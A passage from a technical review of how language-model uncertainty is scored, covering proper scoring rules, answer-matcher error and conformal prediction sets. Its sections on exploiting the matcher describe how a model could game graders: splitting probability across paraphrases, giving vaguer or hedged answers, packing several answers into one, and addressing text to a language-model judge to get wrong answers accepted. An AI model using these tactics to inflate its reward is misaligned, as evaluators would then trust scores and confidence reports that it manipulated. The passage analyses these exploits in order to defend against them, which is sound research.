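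Other kernels give partial credit for similar answers. Gruber and Buettner use text embeddings and take the first term, with its sign reversed, as an uncertainty measure called kernel entropy. It predicted the correctness of answers on CoQA and TriviaQA better than existing measures did. Like semantic entropy, it does not use the true answer, so it is not a scoring rule.

Sampling also avoids the obstacle described earlier, that computing an exact Brier score over strings requires the probability of every possible string. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) avoid it by applying the Brier score to each token's distribution separately. If all the token probabilities are right, so are the probabilities of whole strings. But this method trains the model on wordings rather than meanings. In their experiments, translation and summarization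 models trained from scratch with the Brier score also learned more slowly than those trained with the log score, and gave worse results.

### Training the sampled distribution

As explained earlier, ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness pushes a model towards its most common answer. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, relates this effect to the Brier score. If q(a) is the share of samples that give answer a, the Brier skill score is 2q(true answer) − Σq(a)². Rearranging gives

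q(true answer) = ½ × BSS + ½ × Σq(a)².

The left side is the chance that one sample is right, which ordinary training maximizes. The last term, which Fan calls the sharpening term, is half the chance that two samples agree. It increases whenever the model concentrates its probability on one answer, right or wrong.

Removing this term changes which behaviour scores best. In the earlier example, one answer was right on 70% of similar questions and another on 30%, and a reward for correctness favoured always giving the first. Under the Brier skill score, always giving the first answer averages 0.40, while sampling the two answers in those proportions averages 0.58.

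Fan's method, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), removes the sharpening term for most of training. Each sample's reward is 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the share of the other samples that give the same answer. In the Australian example, the reward is 1 − 5/9 = 0.44 for each Canberra sample, −2/9 = −0.22 for each Sydney sample and 0 for the Melbourne sample. The most common wrong answer gets the largest penalty. PSPO still works when all the samples are wrong, whereas a reward for correctness alone gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing.

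GRPO, a widely used training method, subtracts the average reward of a question's samples from each sample's reward. With Fan's reward, this would bring back part of the sharpening term, with a weight of 1/7 for eight samples, so PSPO includes a correction. The log score is harder to use because no finite number of samples gives an unbiased estimate of it. For instance, if the right answer does not appear in ten samples, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, even if the true probability is 5%.

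In the last fifth of training, PSPO gradually restores the sharpening term to improve the accuracy of single answers. By the end, the objective again rewards only correctness, not calibrated answer shares.

Fan tested PSPO in simulations with five possible answers per question. In one, the model had no information that could separate questions with different right answers. In another, it could learn to separate them, but more slowly than it could learn to favour common answers. The table gives the chance that one sample is right and the chance that at least one of 16 is right:

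| Training | No useful information: 1 sample | 16 samples | Slow learning: 1 sample | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.769 | 0.866 |
| PSPO, first stage only | 0.466 | 0.903 | 0.723 | 0.978 |
| PSPO, both stages | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.754 | 0.958 |

Without useful information, GRPO trained the model to give the same answer almost every time, so 16 samples were barely better than one. The first stage of PSPO kept less common correct answers available but greatly reduced single-sample accuracy. Restoring the sharpening term reversed much of both effects.

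So far, the evidence from real language models concerns only the problem that PSPO is meant to solve. After 150 steps of GRPO, the single-sample accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 rose from 51.5% to 55.7% at temperature 0.6, but the chance of at least one right answer in 16 samples stayed at 83.6%. On harder competition problems, that chance fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. Tests of PSPO on large models are still in progress, and the simulation results do not include calibration error.

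### Scoring text that contains no probabilities

Sometimes a forecaster writes only prose. A student reviewing a classmate's proof might write that the base case is correct and not mention the induction step. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) turn such text into numbers that a proper scoring rule can evaluate. They treat the instructor's review as the truth, so a student's review is scored as a forecast of the instructor's.

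A language model first turns the instructor's reviews of many submissions to the same assignment into a list of points, such as "the induction step is correct". It then checks which points the instructor agrees or disagrees with in each review. A point's prior probability is how often the instructor agrees with it. The language model then reads the student's review and assigns each point 1 if the student agrees, 0 if the student disagrees, or the prior if the review does not mention it. A scoring rule compares these numbers with the instructor's review of the same submission.

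For example, if the instructor finds the induction step correct in 80% of submissions, the scoring treats a student who does not mention it as reporting a 0.8 probability that it is correct. Under the quadratic rule 1 − (report − truth)², a student who has not checked the step has an expected score of 0.84 for saying nothing, 0.80 for calling it correct and 0.20 for calling it wrong, so saying nothing is best unless the student has information beyond the 80% rate. In their experiments on text, Wu and Hartline use a different proper rule, which gives a higher score for correctly reporting something unusual.

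The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that the language model summarizes and interprets every text perfectly. It also assumes that, on each point, the writer either knows the truth or knows only the prior. The theorem does not cover a reviewer who is 70% confident that a step is wrong, because the numerical report cannot represent partial belief.

A weaker guarantee holds even when the language model makes mistakes. A student who has not looked at the submission cannot get a higher expected score than by reporting the prior, however manipulative the text they write. The numbers the language model extracts from that text contain no information about this submission, and a proper rule gives uninformed reports at most the prior's expected score. Students who have read the submission might still gain by exploiting the language model's mistakes. Asking GPT directly to compare a student's review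 with the instructor's does not provide even this guarantee, and Wu and Hartline found ways to manipulate GPT into giving higher scores.

In a test on 628 peer reviews from three university courses, the method's scores agreed with students' overall grades better than the instructor's scores for the reviews did.

A proper rule can still rank texts differently from human readers, for instance by giving a remark about typos as much weight as one about a broken proof. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore choose the proper rule with the smallest mean squared difference from a reference score, such as a human grade. Their rule agreed with human preferences better than earlier ones did. Because it uses the same conversion of text into numbers, its incentives still depend on how accurately the language model interprets the text.

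## How does the judge of correctness distort the score?

Every score described so far takes the answer matcher's verdict as the outcome, and matchers make mistakes. Suppose a matcher accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b. If an answer has probability p of being right, the matcher accepts it with probability

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

A proper score rewards a model for reporting the probability that the matcher will accept its answer, not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the answer is right with probability p = 0.9, and the matcher accepts wrong answers at a rate of a = 0.02 and rejects right ones at a rate of b = 0.05. The best report is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.857, so a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by about four percentage points at 90% confidence.

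The matcher accepts an answer with probability m = a + (1 − a − b)p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, a is the matcher's false acceptance rate (0.02), and b is its false rejection rate (0.05). A model scores best by reporting m as its confidence, so its best reports range only from 0.02 to 0.95, even when it is certain. False acceptances matter most on hard questions. If a model is right 10% of the time, this matcher accepts 11.3% of its answers, and about 16% of the accepted answers are wrong.

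The matcher's error rates can also differ between answers, which can change which answer earns the most reward. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the matcher always judges it correctly. Another has a 50% chance, and the matcher always accepts it when it is right but also accepts it 30% of the time when it is wrong, because of its wording. The matcher therefore accepts the first answer with probability m = 0.6 and the second with probability m = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Under the correctness-plus-Brier reward, the best confidence report earns m² on average, which is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.42 for the second, so training would favour the answer that is less likely to be right.

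### How accurate are matchers?

A matcher does much better when it can see the reference answer. In a study of answer matching, Chandak and colleagues measured how closely matchers agreed with a rule-based checker on mathematics problems. They used Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. On science and general-knowledge questions, when leading models judged answers without a reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

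Regrading the same answers is a weaker test because a judge can repeat its mistakes consistently, so high agreement doesn't show that the judge is accurate. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) regraded 300 answers about solar cells and got the same verdict 99.7% of the time with a reference answer and 97.3% without one.

For the abstention experiments described earlier, Moon tested three graders against human-checked labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. The main grader, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies, and a second language model agreed on 95.4%. A program that looked for the reference answer or a known alias agreed on only 83.8%. Replacing the main grader with this program changed the result for two of the study's preregistered hypotheses.

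*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used an automated judge, only 14 compared it with human judgements.

### Length bias

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of matcher affects the results. They evaluated eight uncertainty measures on four question sets, using four models of about 7 billion parameters each that answered in full sentences, and changed only the matcher. To see which matchers to trust, they had four people judge each of 450 answers from one of the models.

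| Matcher | How it decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and SQuAD F1 | Word overlap, with a penalty for extra words | Often poor and sensitive to the threshold |
| BERTScore and SentenceBERT | Similarity of embeddings | Often poor and sensitive to the threshold |
| ROUGE-L recall | All the reference's words must appear in order | Next best after the language models |
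| AlignScore | A small language model trained to check factual consistency | Among the best |
| Prompted judge | Qwen2.5-72B compares the answer with the reference | Among the best |

The ranking of the uncertainty measures changed with the matcher, but it was more stable across the last three matchers, which agreed best with people. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty was competitive with established methods under the word-overlap and embedding matchers but ranked last under the language-model judges.

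Word overlap penalizes long answers, even correct ones. ROUGE-L F1 combines the share of the reference's words found in the answer with the share of the answer's words found in the reference. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1). "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7 ≈ 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, no correct answer longer than three words would pass. A threshold of 0.1 allows up to 19 words.

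The probability of a string also falls with length, as explained in the first section. An uncertainty measure based on it therefore gives low confidence to the same long answers that the matcher wrongly rejects, which raises the measured AUROC. Suppose four short answers have confidence 0.8 and four long ones have confidence 0.4, and half of each group is right. Confidence is unrelated to correctness, so the true AUROC is 0.5. If the matcher rejects the two long right answers, two short answers are marked right and the other six answers are marked wrong, and the measured AUROC is 10/12 ≈ 0.83.

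Santilli and colleagues prove that errors unrelated to the uncertainty measure do much less harm. Let u be the share of accepted answers that are really right and v the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. Their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u + v − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

As long as u + v is above 1, such errors pull every measure's score towards 0.5 without changing the measures' expected ranking. When errors depend on something that also affects the uncertainty measure, such as answer length, the ranking can change.

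*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for a matcher that reverses each verdict at random with probability e: measured AUROC = (1 − 2e) × true AUROC + e. The two formulas agree when half the answers are right, but not in general. If 90% of answers are right and e = 0.1, then u = 0.988 and v = 0.5, so a perfect measure would get an AUROC of 0.74, whereas the simpler formula gives 0.90. Even random matcher errors can therefore distort comparisons between models with different accuracy.

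### Good measures can look worse than bad ones

Ilia and Aziz collected human judgements of answers from four small models to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 questions from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. They ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with automated judges. They called a judge good if its F1 score against the human labels was above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3. (F1 here combines how many right answers the judge accepts with how many of its acceptances are correct.) The table gives average AUROCs for two of the models on TriviaQA:

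| Model | Measure and its rank under human labels | Human labels | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Stated confidence (1st) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B | Semantic entropy (4th) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 7B | Agreement with samples (1st) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B | Entropy over strings (7th) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

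AUROC usually fell most for the most informative measures. Random judging errors could explain some of this pattern, since they shrink every measure's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion. But on average they cannot raise an AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96. That increase could occur if the judge and the measure both depend on a property such as length. It could also be chance, because each result rests on only 100 answers and a bad judge may accept very few of them.

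A judge's F1 score only roughly predicted its effect on the ranking. Judges with scores of 0.8 to 0.9 still differed in how closely their rankings matched the human one, because the effect of a mistake depends on the confidence assigned to the answer. Rejecting a correct high-confidence answer makes the uncertainty measure look worse, while rejecting a correct low-confidence answer can make it look better.

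Researchers can also make their own method look better by choosing a matcher that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately picked the most favourable matcher for each uncertainty measure. G-NLL, the measure based on a single greedy answer, then finished in the top three in 69% of cases, up from 38% under an average of language-model judges. The share for answer length rose from 31% to 56%.

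### Reducing and correcting the errors

Tasks with exact checks avoid the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest writing tasks whose constraints a program can verify and programming problems with unit tests. For other questions, they compute AUROC separately with several judge models and prompts, then average the results, which reduces noise but cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. With one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC was as high as 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved this, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

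If people label some of the answers, researchers can also estimate a and b and correct the measured accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes this approach. Solving the formula at the start of this section for p, with accuracy in place of the probability for one answer, gives

true accuracy = (share accepted − a) / (1 − a − b).

With the earlier error rates, a measured share of 0.857 gives a corrected share of (0.857 − 0.02) / 0.93 = 0.90. The confidence interval must account for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the test questions. For example, with 100 labelled right answers, an estimate of b = 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off between using only the small labelled set, which gives a noisy estimate, and using only the large set of machine verdicts,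 which gives a biased one.

The labels may be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated error rates then measure agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. The correction also applies only to averages. It does not identify which verdicts were wrong, so it cannot repair an AUROC distorted by length.

Ilia and Aziz recommend testing a judge on the comparison it will be used for, by checking whether its ranking of the uncertainty measures matches the ranking from human labels. In their experiments, relatively few labels were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

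Another shared bias can arise when the same model computes a measure and judges correctness. Santilli and colleagues warn that this may make the measure look too good. Hoche and colleagues labeled their encoder's training answers with one judge and the test answers with a judge from a different model family. In their forecasting work, Chandak and colleagues likewise trained with a small Qwen3 matcher and evaluated with Llama 4 Scout. The two matchers agreed on about 97% of verdicts and were at least 95% accurate in manual checks.

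### Splitting an answer into paraphrases

The errors so far were accidental, but a model can also choose answers that exploit the matcher. The calculations in the rest of this section are derivations, not observed behaviour, except where a source reports an experiment or a real case.

Suppose a model may name several answers and believes that Slovenia has a 0.3 chance of being right. Under the Brier skill score, naming it once with probability 0.3 has an expected score of 0.09. The model could instead enter "Slovenia", "Republic of Slovenia" and "the Slovenian state" with probability 0.3 each. What this earns depends on how the scorer handles duplicates:

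| Entries and treatment | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry at 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Three at 0.3, each credited and squared separately | 1.53 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Three at 0.3, each charged as its own error | −0.47 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Three at 0.3, merged into one at 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| Three at 0.1, merged into one at 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

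In the second row, each matching entry earns 2 × 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.51, so the total exceeds 1, the supposed maximum. The third row applies the formula literally. Every matching entry should then have had probability 1, so each one incurs a penalty of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Splitting probability between two names for the same thing therefore lowers the score heavily, even if the model did not identify them as equivalent.

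Merging duplicates and adding their probabilities before scoring removes both problems. Only the total for Slovenia then affects the score, and 0.3 is again the best total. In FutureSim, Goel and colleagues use a language model to group equivalent predictions before scoring. They instruct it to group a new prediction with an existing one if the new one means the same thing or is more specific, but not if it is vaguer. "Ljubljana, Slovenia" would therefore join an existing "Slovenia", but "Slovenia" would not join an existing "Ljubljana, Slovenia", so the order of the entries can affect the result.

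### Vague answers and several answers in one

A model can raise its expected score by giving a vaguer answer, if the matcher accepts it. For example, a model might give Slovenia a 30% chance of being correct but be 95% sure that the answer is somewhere in Europe. If it reports its confidence honestly, "a European country" has an expected score of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for "Slovenia". Both reports are calibrated, and no proper scoring rule determines how precise an answer must be.

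The question and the matcher have to set how specific an answer must be. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting questions specify the accepted format, such as a person's full name as given in an official announcement. The matcher in FutureSim rejects predictions that are vaguer than the true answer and accepts more specific ones, so if the reference is "1998", it may accept "3 March 1998" even when the event took place in October of that year.

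Packing several answers into one string gives a similar advantage. Suppose a model gives Slovenia, Croatia and Austria probabilities of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2. If the matcher accepts any string that contains the right country, "Slovenia, Croatia or Austria" has a 0.75 chance of acceptance and an expected score of 0.56. Naming the three countries separately would score 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.2² ≈ 0.19. Santilli and colleagues note that ROUGE-L recall can be exploited this way because it ignores everything in the answer except the reference's words.

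*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of how models use long chat histories, describes five replies in which the model wrote that it had found nothing relevant and then gave general advice. The advice happened to include the reference answer, and the automated grader accepted all five replies.

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, deliberately tried to produce such errors. They prompted two models to write long answers, to hedge between several answers when unsure, or to put the correct answer first and contradict it later. Four matchers graded their answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Overall, the manipulated answers scored lower than ordinary ones, except when the smallest matcher, Gemma 2 2B, graded GPQA Diamond. That matcher sometimes accepted every answer in a group.

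Hedging raised scores slightly in some conditions. When matchers could give partial credit on GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B's hedged answers scored higher on average than its ordinary answers in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 0.22 standard deviations. With a yes-or-no verdict, hedging turned a rejected answer into an accepted one on at most 9.4% of questions. With partial credit, it raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, although these figures count even the smallest increase.

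These results are reassuring about simple tricks, but they do not show what a model could learn by training against a matcher. The prompts were the same for every question and did not adapt to the matcher's verdicts. The hedging prompt could also make an answer worse. In the paper's example, the ordinary answer gives a scaling factor of 1/9, while the hedged one mentions only a factor "related to the square of the atomic number".

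One remedy is to require a single final answer in a marked place and send only that to the matcher. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) required exactly one boxed answer and a yes-or-no verdict. In a manual check of 100 outputs, the judge disagreed with a person once, over a long paraphrase. The matcher still needs an instruction to reject lists, because a box can hold "Slovenia or Croatia". A model can instead spread its probability by naming the countries separately and giving each its own number.

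### Text addressed to the judge

A language-model judge reads the answer as part of its prompt, so an answer can include text meant to influence the verdict rather than answer the question. If such text gets wrong answers accepted half the time, a model whose answers are all wrong can report a confidence of 0.5 and look perfectly calibrated. It would earn an expected reward of 0.25 under the correctness-plus-Brier rule, compared with zero for an honest "Unknown".

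Sending the judge only a short extracted answer excludes most such text. The solar-cell study also removed structured data from the end of each answer and hid which system wrote the answer, to keep formatting and identity from swaying the verdict. Wu and Hartline's method, described earlier, also limits the judge's role because a separate numerical rule calculates the score.

Chandak and colleagues did not test deliberate manipulation in their answer-matching study. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, because a model that does well only when a language model grades it is suspect.

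## What do conformal prediction sets guarantee for free-form answers?

A prediction set lists several candidate answers, and conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to decide how many to include. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a way to produce sets with a coverage chosen in advance. This works even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. Poor probabilities make the sets larger but do not change the coverage.

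### Setting the cut-off

Suppose we have 99 calibration questions with known answers, and a complete list of candidate answers for each. Each candidate gets a score, such as one minus the probability the model assigns it, with higher scores for less plausible candidates. We sort the scores of the 99 correct answers from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. For a new question, we keep every candidate whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

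If the 90th score is 0.75, the set keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.25. In the Australian example, with Canberra at 0.6, Sydney at 0.3 and Melbourne at 0.1, the set would be {Canberra, Sydney}.

To see why this gives 90% coverage, add the score of the new question's correct answer to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. In 90 of them it is at or below the cut-off, and the set then contains the correct answer. In general, for coverage 1 − α with n calibration questions, the cut-off is the score at rank

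⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight questions and a 90% target, the formula asks for the ninth of eight scores, so the set has to include every candidate.

The argument requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. Calibrating on trivia and then answering medical questions would violate this, as would questions that get harder over time.

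Coverage is also only an average over questions. A method that covers every easy question and 80% of the hard ones meets a 90% target if the two kinds are equally common. The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well. True coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a beta distribution, as Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky user could get 85% coverage.

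### When no sample is right

For free-form answers, the candidates have to come from samples, and the correct answer may not be among them. If the samples include it for only 80% of questions, prediction sets built from those samples can't achieve more than 80% coverage.

Calibration has the same limit. If the samples for 20 of the 99 calibration questions contain no correct answer, those questions get an infinite score. The 90th-smallest score is then infinite too, so the set would have to include every possible answer.

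More samples help only when the model has some chance of being right. For example, if each independent sample is right with probability 0.3, seven samples contain a right answer at least 90% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92. Unlike some methods, the four below do not assume that the samples always contain a right answer.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates a rule for when to stop sampling. The method discards a sample if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when the confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. It tries many combinations of these three thresholds on the calibration questions and keeps those that pass a statistical test. If only one combination is tested, on 100 questions with a 90% target, it passes with at most four failures. If the true failure rate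 were 10%, four or fewer failures would occur 2.4% of the time, but five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time, which is above the test's 5% limit.

The guarantee is that, for at least 95% of calibration sets, the chosen thresholds cover at least the target share of new questions. The researchers tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large as a rule that only counted samples. On the two tasks with longer texts, the counting rule's sets were about as small as the others. When no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method returns nothing for any question.

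Shahrokhi and colleagues avoid this all-or-nothing behaviour by predicting how many samples each question needs. A small model estimates, from the question alone, the chance f that one sample is right. The number of samples required for coverage 1 − α is then roughly

ln α / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

Since f is only an estimate, conformal calibration adds a fixed number of extra samples. With f = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 7, and a correction of 4 would raise that to 11. With f = 0.05, the formula gives 45, more than the budget of 25 samples, so the method abstains on that question.

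Prediction sets are guaranteed to contain a right answer at the target rate, averaged over questions, but an abstention counts as a set of every possible answer and therefore as a success. On the MATH competition problems, GPT-4o-mini found a right answer within 25 samples about 85% of the time. A predictor could reach 90% by abstaining on 5% of the problems if it chose only problems where the samples contained no right answer, but it would have to abstain on a third of them if it chose at random (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.85 = 0.9). Quach and colleagues' method returned nothing on MATH for targets above about 80%. At a target of about 90%, the better version of the new method gave at least 45% of questions a finite set with a right answer on MATH, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The two methods' sets were similar in size at targets of 70% or lower. At higher targets, the older method's sets were smaller, but it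 abstained so often that almost no questions received a finite set with a right answer.

Another option is to guarantee coverage only for target failure rates that the samples can achieve. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest such rate from the calibration questions. If 20 of 99 calibration questions have no right sample, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 20/100 = 0.20. Its calibration rule needs 21/100, because it also allows for a failure on the new question. The difference is negligible with the thousands of questions used in the paper.

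The experiments covered five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and six datasets, including TriviaQA and medical and financial questions, with 20 samples per question. Coverage usually missed its target when the permitted failure rate was below the minimum failure rate, and met it otherwise. Sets became smaller as the permitted failure rate rose, and merging near-identical answers made them smaller still. Taking more samples lowered the minimum failure rate, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

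The minimum also depends on the answer matcher. Here an answer counted as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough, and loosening that threshold lowered the minimum even though the answers were no better. Hoche and colleagues found that general-purpose embeddings can give high similarity scores to answers that get the key fact wrong, so the sets for some covered questions may contain no right answer.

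Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measures how close sets come to the limit. The method rewords each question five times, samples ten answers to each version and groups all 50 into meaning clusters, so a set contains meanings rather than strings. The table shows some of the results for a 90% target:

| Dataset | Model | Right answer among samples | Coverage | Average meanings per set |
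|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| AmbigQA | Ministral 3 8B | 73.3% | 73.3% | 3.90 |
| PopQA | Ministral 3 8B | 48.7% | 48.7% | 3.57 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 E4B | 20.7% | 20.7% | 1.66 |

In 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, coverage equalled the share of questions with a right answer among the samples. Coverage reached 90% in only two combinations. The SimpleQA sets were small because the model's 50 answers contained few distinct meanings, and most of those meanings were wrong. A small set is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the answer. Moving from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-32B raised the share of questions with a right answer among the samples only from 61.1% to 66.0%.

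Azizi proves a 90% guarantee for questions whose samples contain a right answer, provided that calibration uses only such questions. If they make up 80% of all questions, the guaranteed coverage overall is at most 72%. The user can't tell which questions have a right sample, so Azizi trains a classifier to predict this from the question. Among the questions it selects, coverage must lie between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of selected questions that have no right sample. Average coverage was 74% for the selected questions and 65% for all questions. The classifier finds easier questions but does not improve the sets for the others.

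### Deleting claims until the rest are true

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a single long answer, which is more useful than a list of alternatives to a reader who wants one essay. The method removes claims from the answer until the remaining claims are all correct with a chosen probability. Removing claims makes the answer vaguer, and a vaguer answer is like a larger prediction set because it is compatible with more possible truths. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true wherever in Kentucky he was born, while a statement that names a particular farm is more likely to be wrong.

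The method first splits each calibration answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence. Suppose an answer contains true claims at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and a false one at 0.6. Keeping only the claims above 0.6 removes the false one, so the answer's score is 0.6, the highest confidence given to any of its false claims. With 99 answers and a 90% target, the cut-off is again the 90th-lowest score. If the cut-off is 0.85, this answer loses its false claim and two of its three true ones.

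The sampling limit does not apply here, because the method can always delete the whole answer. The proof requires this option and counts an empty text as correct, so every answer has some cut-off at which it contains no errors.

Using GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of answers with no errors while keeping most of the claims. The share rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore (a test of short biographies), from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, and from 75% to 95% on MATH.

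Later studies had to delete a much larger share of claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, filtering with the earlier study's confidence measure kept only 24% of claims on average. They then trained a weighted combination of four confidence measures to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the share to 39%.

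The other solution is to lower the guaranteed probability for difficult answers. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee left almost all of it. The method chooses a probability for each answer to try to keep at least 70% of its claims. It achieved this for most answers, with well-calibrated probabilities between 50% and 85%. The method produces one text with one probability, which the Brier score can evaluate directly.

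A single cut-off can also treat topics unequally. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, generated 300 long answers in each of eight categories and used GPT-4o to label the claims. They train a small network to predict a suitable cut-off from the question, divide the claims' uncertainty scores by that prediction, and calibrate the rescaled scores as before. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because separate questions set the final cut-off. The table shows four of the categories for Gemma 3 12B, with a target of 80%:

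| Category | Answers with no errors, one cut-off | Answers with no errors, adaptive | Claims deleted, one cut-off | Claims deleted, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Cities | 86.1% | 81.4% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 80.6% |

The adaptive method deletes more claims in categories where a single cut-off leaves too many errors and fewer where that cut-off is too strict. For Mistral 7B, it narrowed the range across categories from 73–86% to 79–82%. It did not make the answers much longer. An average of 3.7 claims per answer survived with Mistral and 4.8 with Gemma, and the filter deleted 82% and 81% of the correct claims, respectively. Some of that loss may come from GPT-4o's labels. In a check of 40 claims, when GPT-4o disagreed with people, it had mostly marked correct claims as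 wrong, which makes the calibrated filter stricter than necessary.

The three studies show that the same kind of guarantee can leave most of an answer or very little of it. Their results do not show a trend over time, because they used different models, questions and confidence measures. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes to avoid deletion by calibrating the distribution that the model's answers come from.

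### Meeting the target without knowing anything

A program can meet a coverage guarantee without any information about the answer. If every question has four candidates and one is correct, a program that lists all four 90% of the time and nothing otherwise has exactly 90% coverage, even though its sets don't depend on the question.

The same trick works for long answers. For an 80% target, a program can leave a random fifth of the answers untouched and delete all the text of the rest. At least 80% of its outputs contain no errors, because an empty text has none. On average, it keeps 20% of the correct claims, slightly more than the 18% and 19% that Rubashevskii and colleagues' adaptive filter kept.

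That filter is better than random deletion, because it removed a larger share of false claims than of true ones. But the difference would not show in the 80% guarantee or in the amount of correct text that survived. Under the guarantee, an answer with one false claim counts the same as an answer with twenty, so an evaluation should also count the false claims that remain. Cherian and colleagues' filter is easier to distinguish from random deletion. At a 90% target, random deletion is sure to keep only 10% of claims, though it could keep more if many of the original answers had no errors.

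A method can also reach a coverage target by abstaining. Azizi reports "augmented coverage", which lets a method add an abstention label to its set and counts the label as correct when no sampled answer matches the reference. One existing rule reached 98.9% by adding the label on 88% of questions, but only 37% of those labels were correct. Azizi's own detector reached 92.4% with the label on 46% of questions, and 57% of those labels were correct. A method that lists every sampled meaning and always adds the label would score 100%, so Azizi recommends also reporting ordinary coverage and the abstention rate. Shahrokhi and colleagues report the share of questions that receive a finite set containing a right answer, which gives no credit for abstaining.

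### Which measures of size favour true probabilities?

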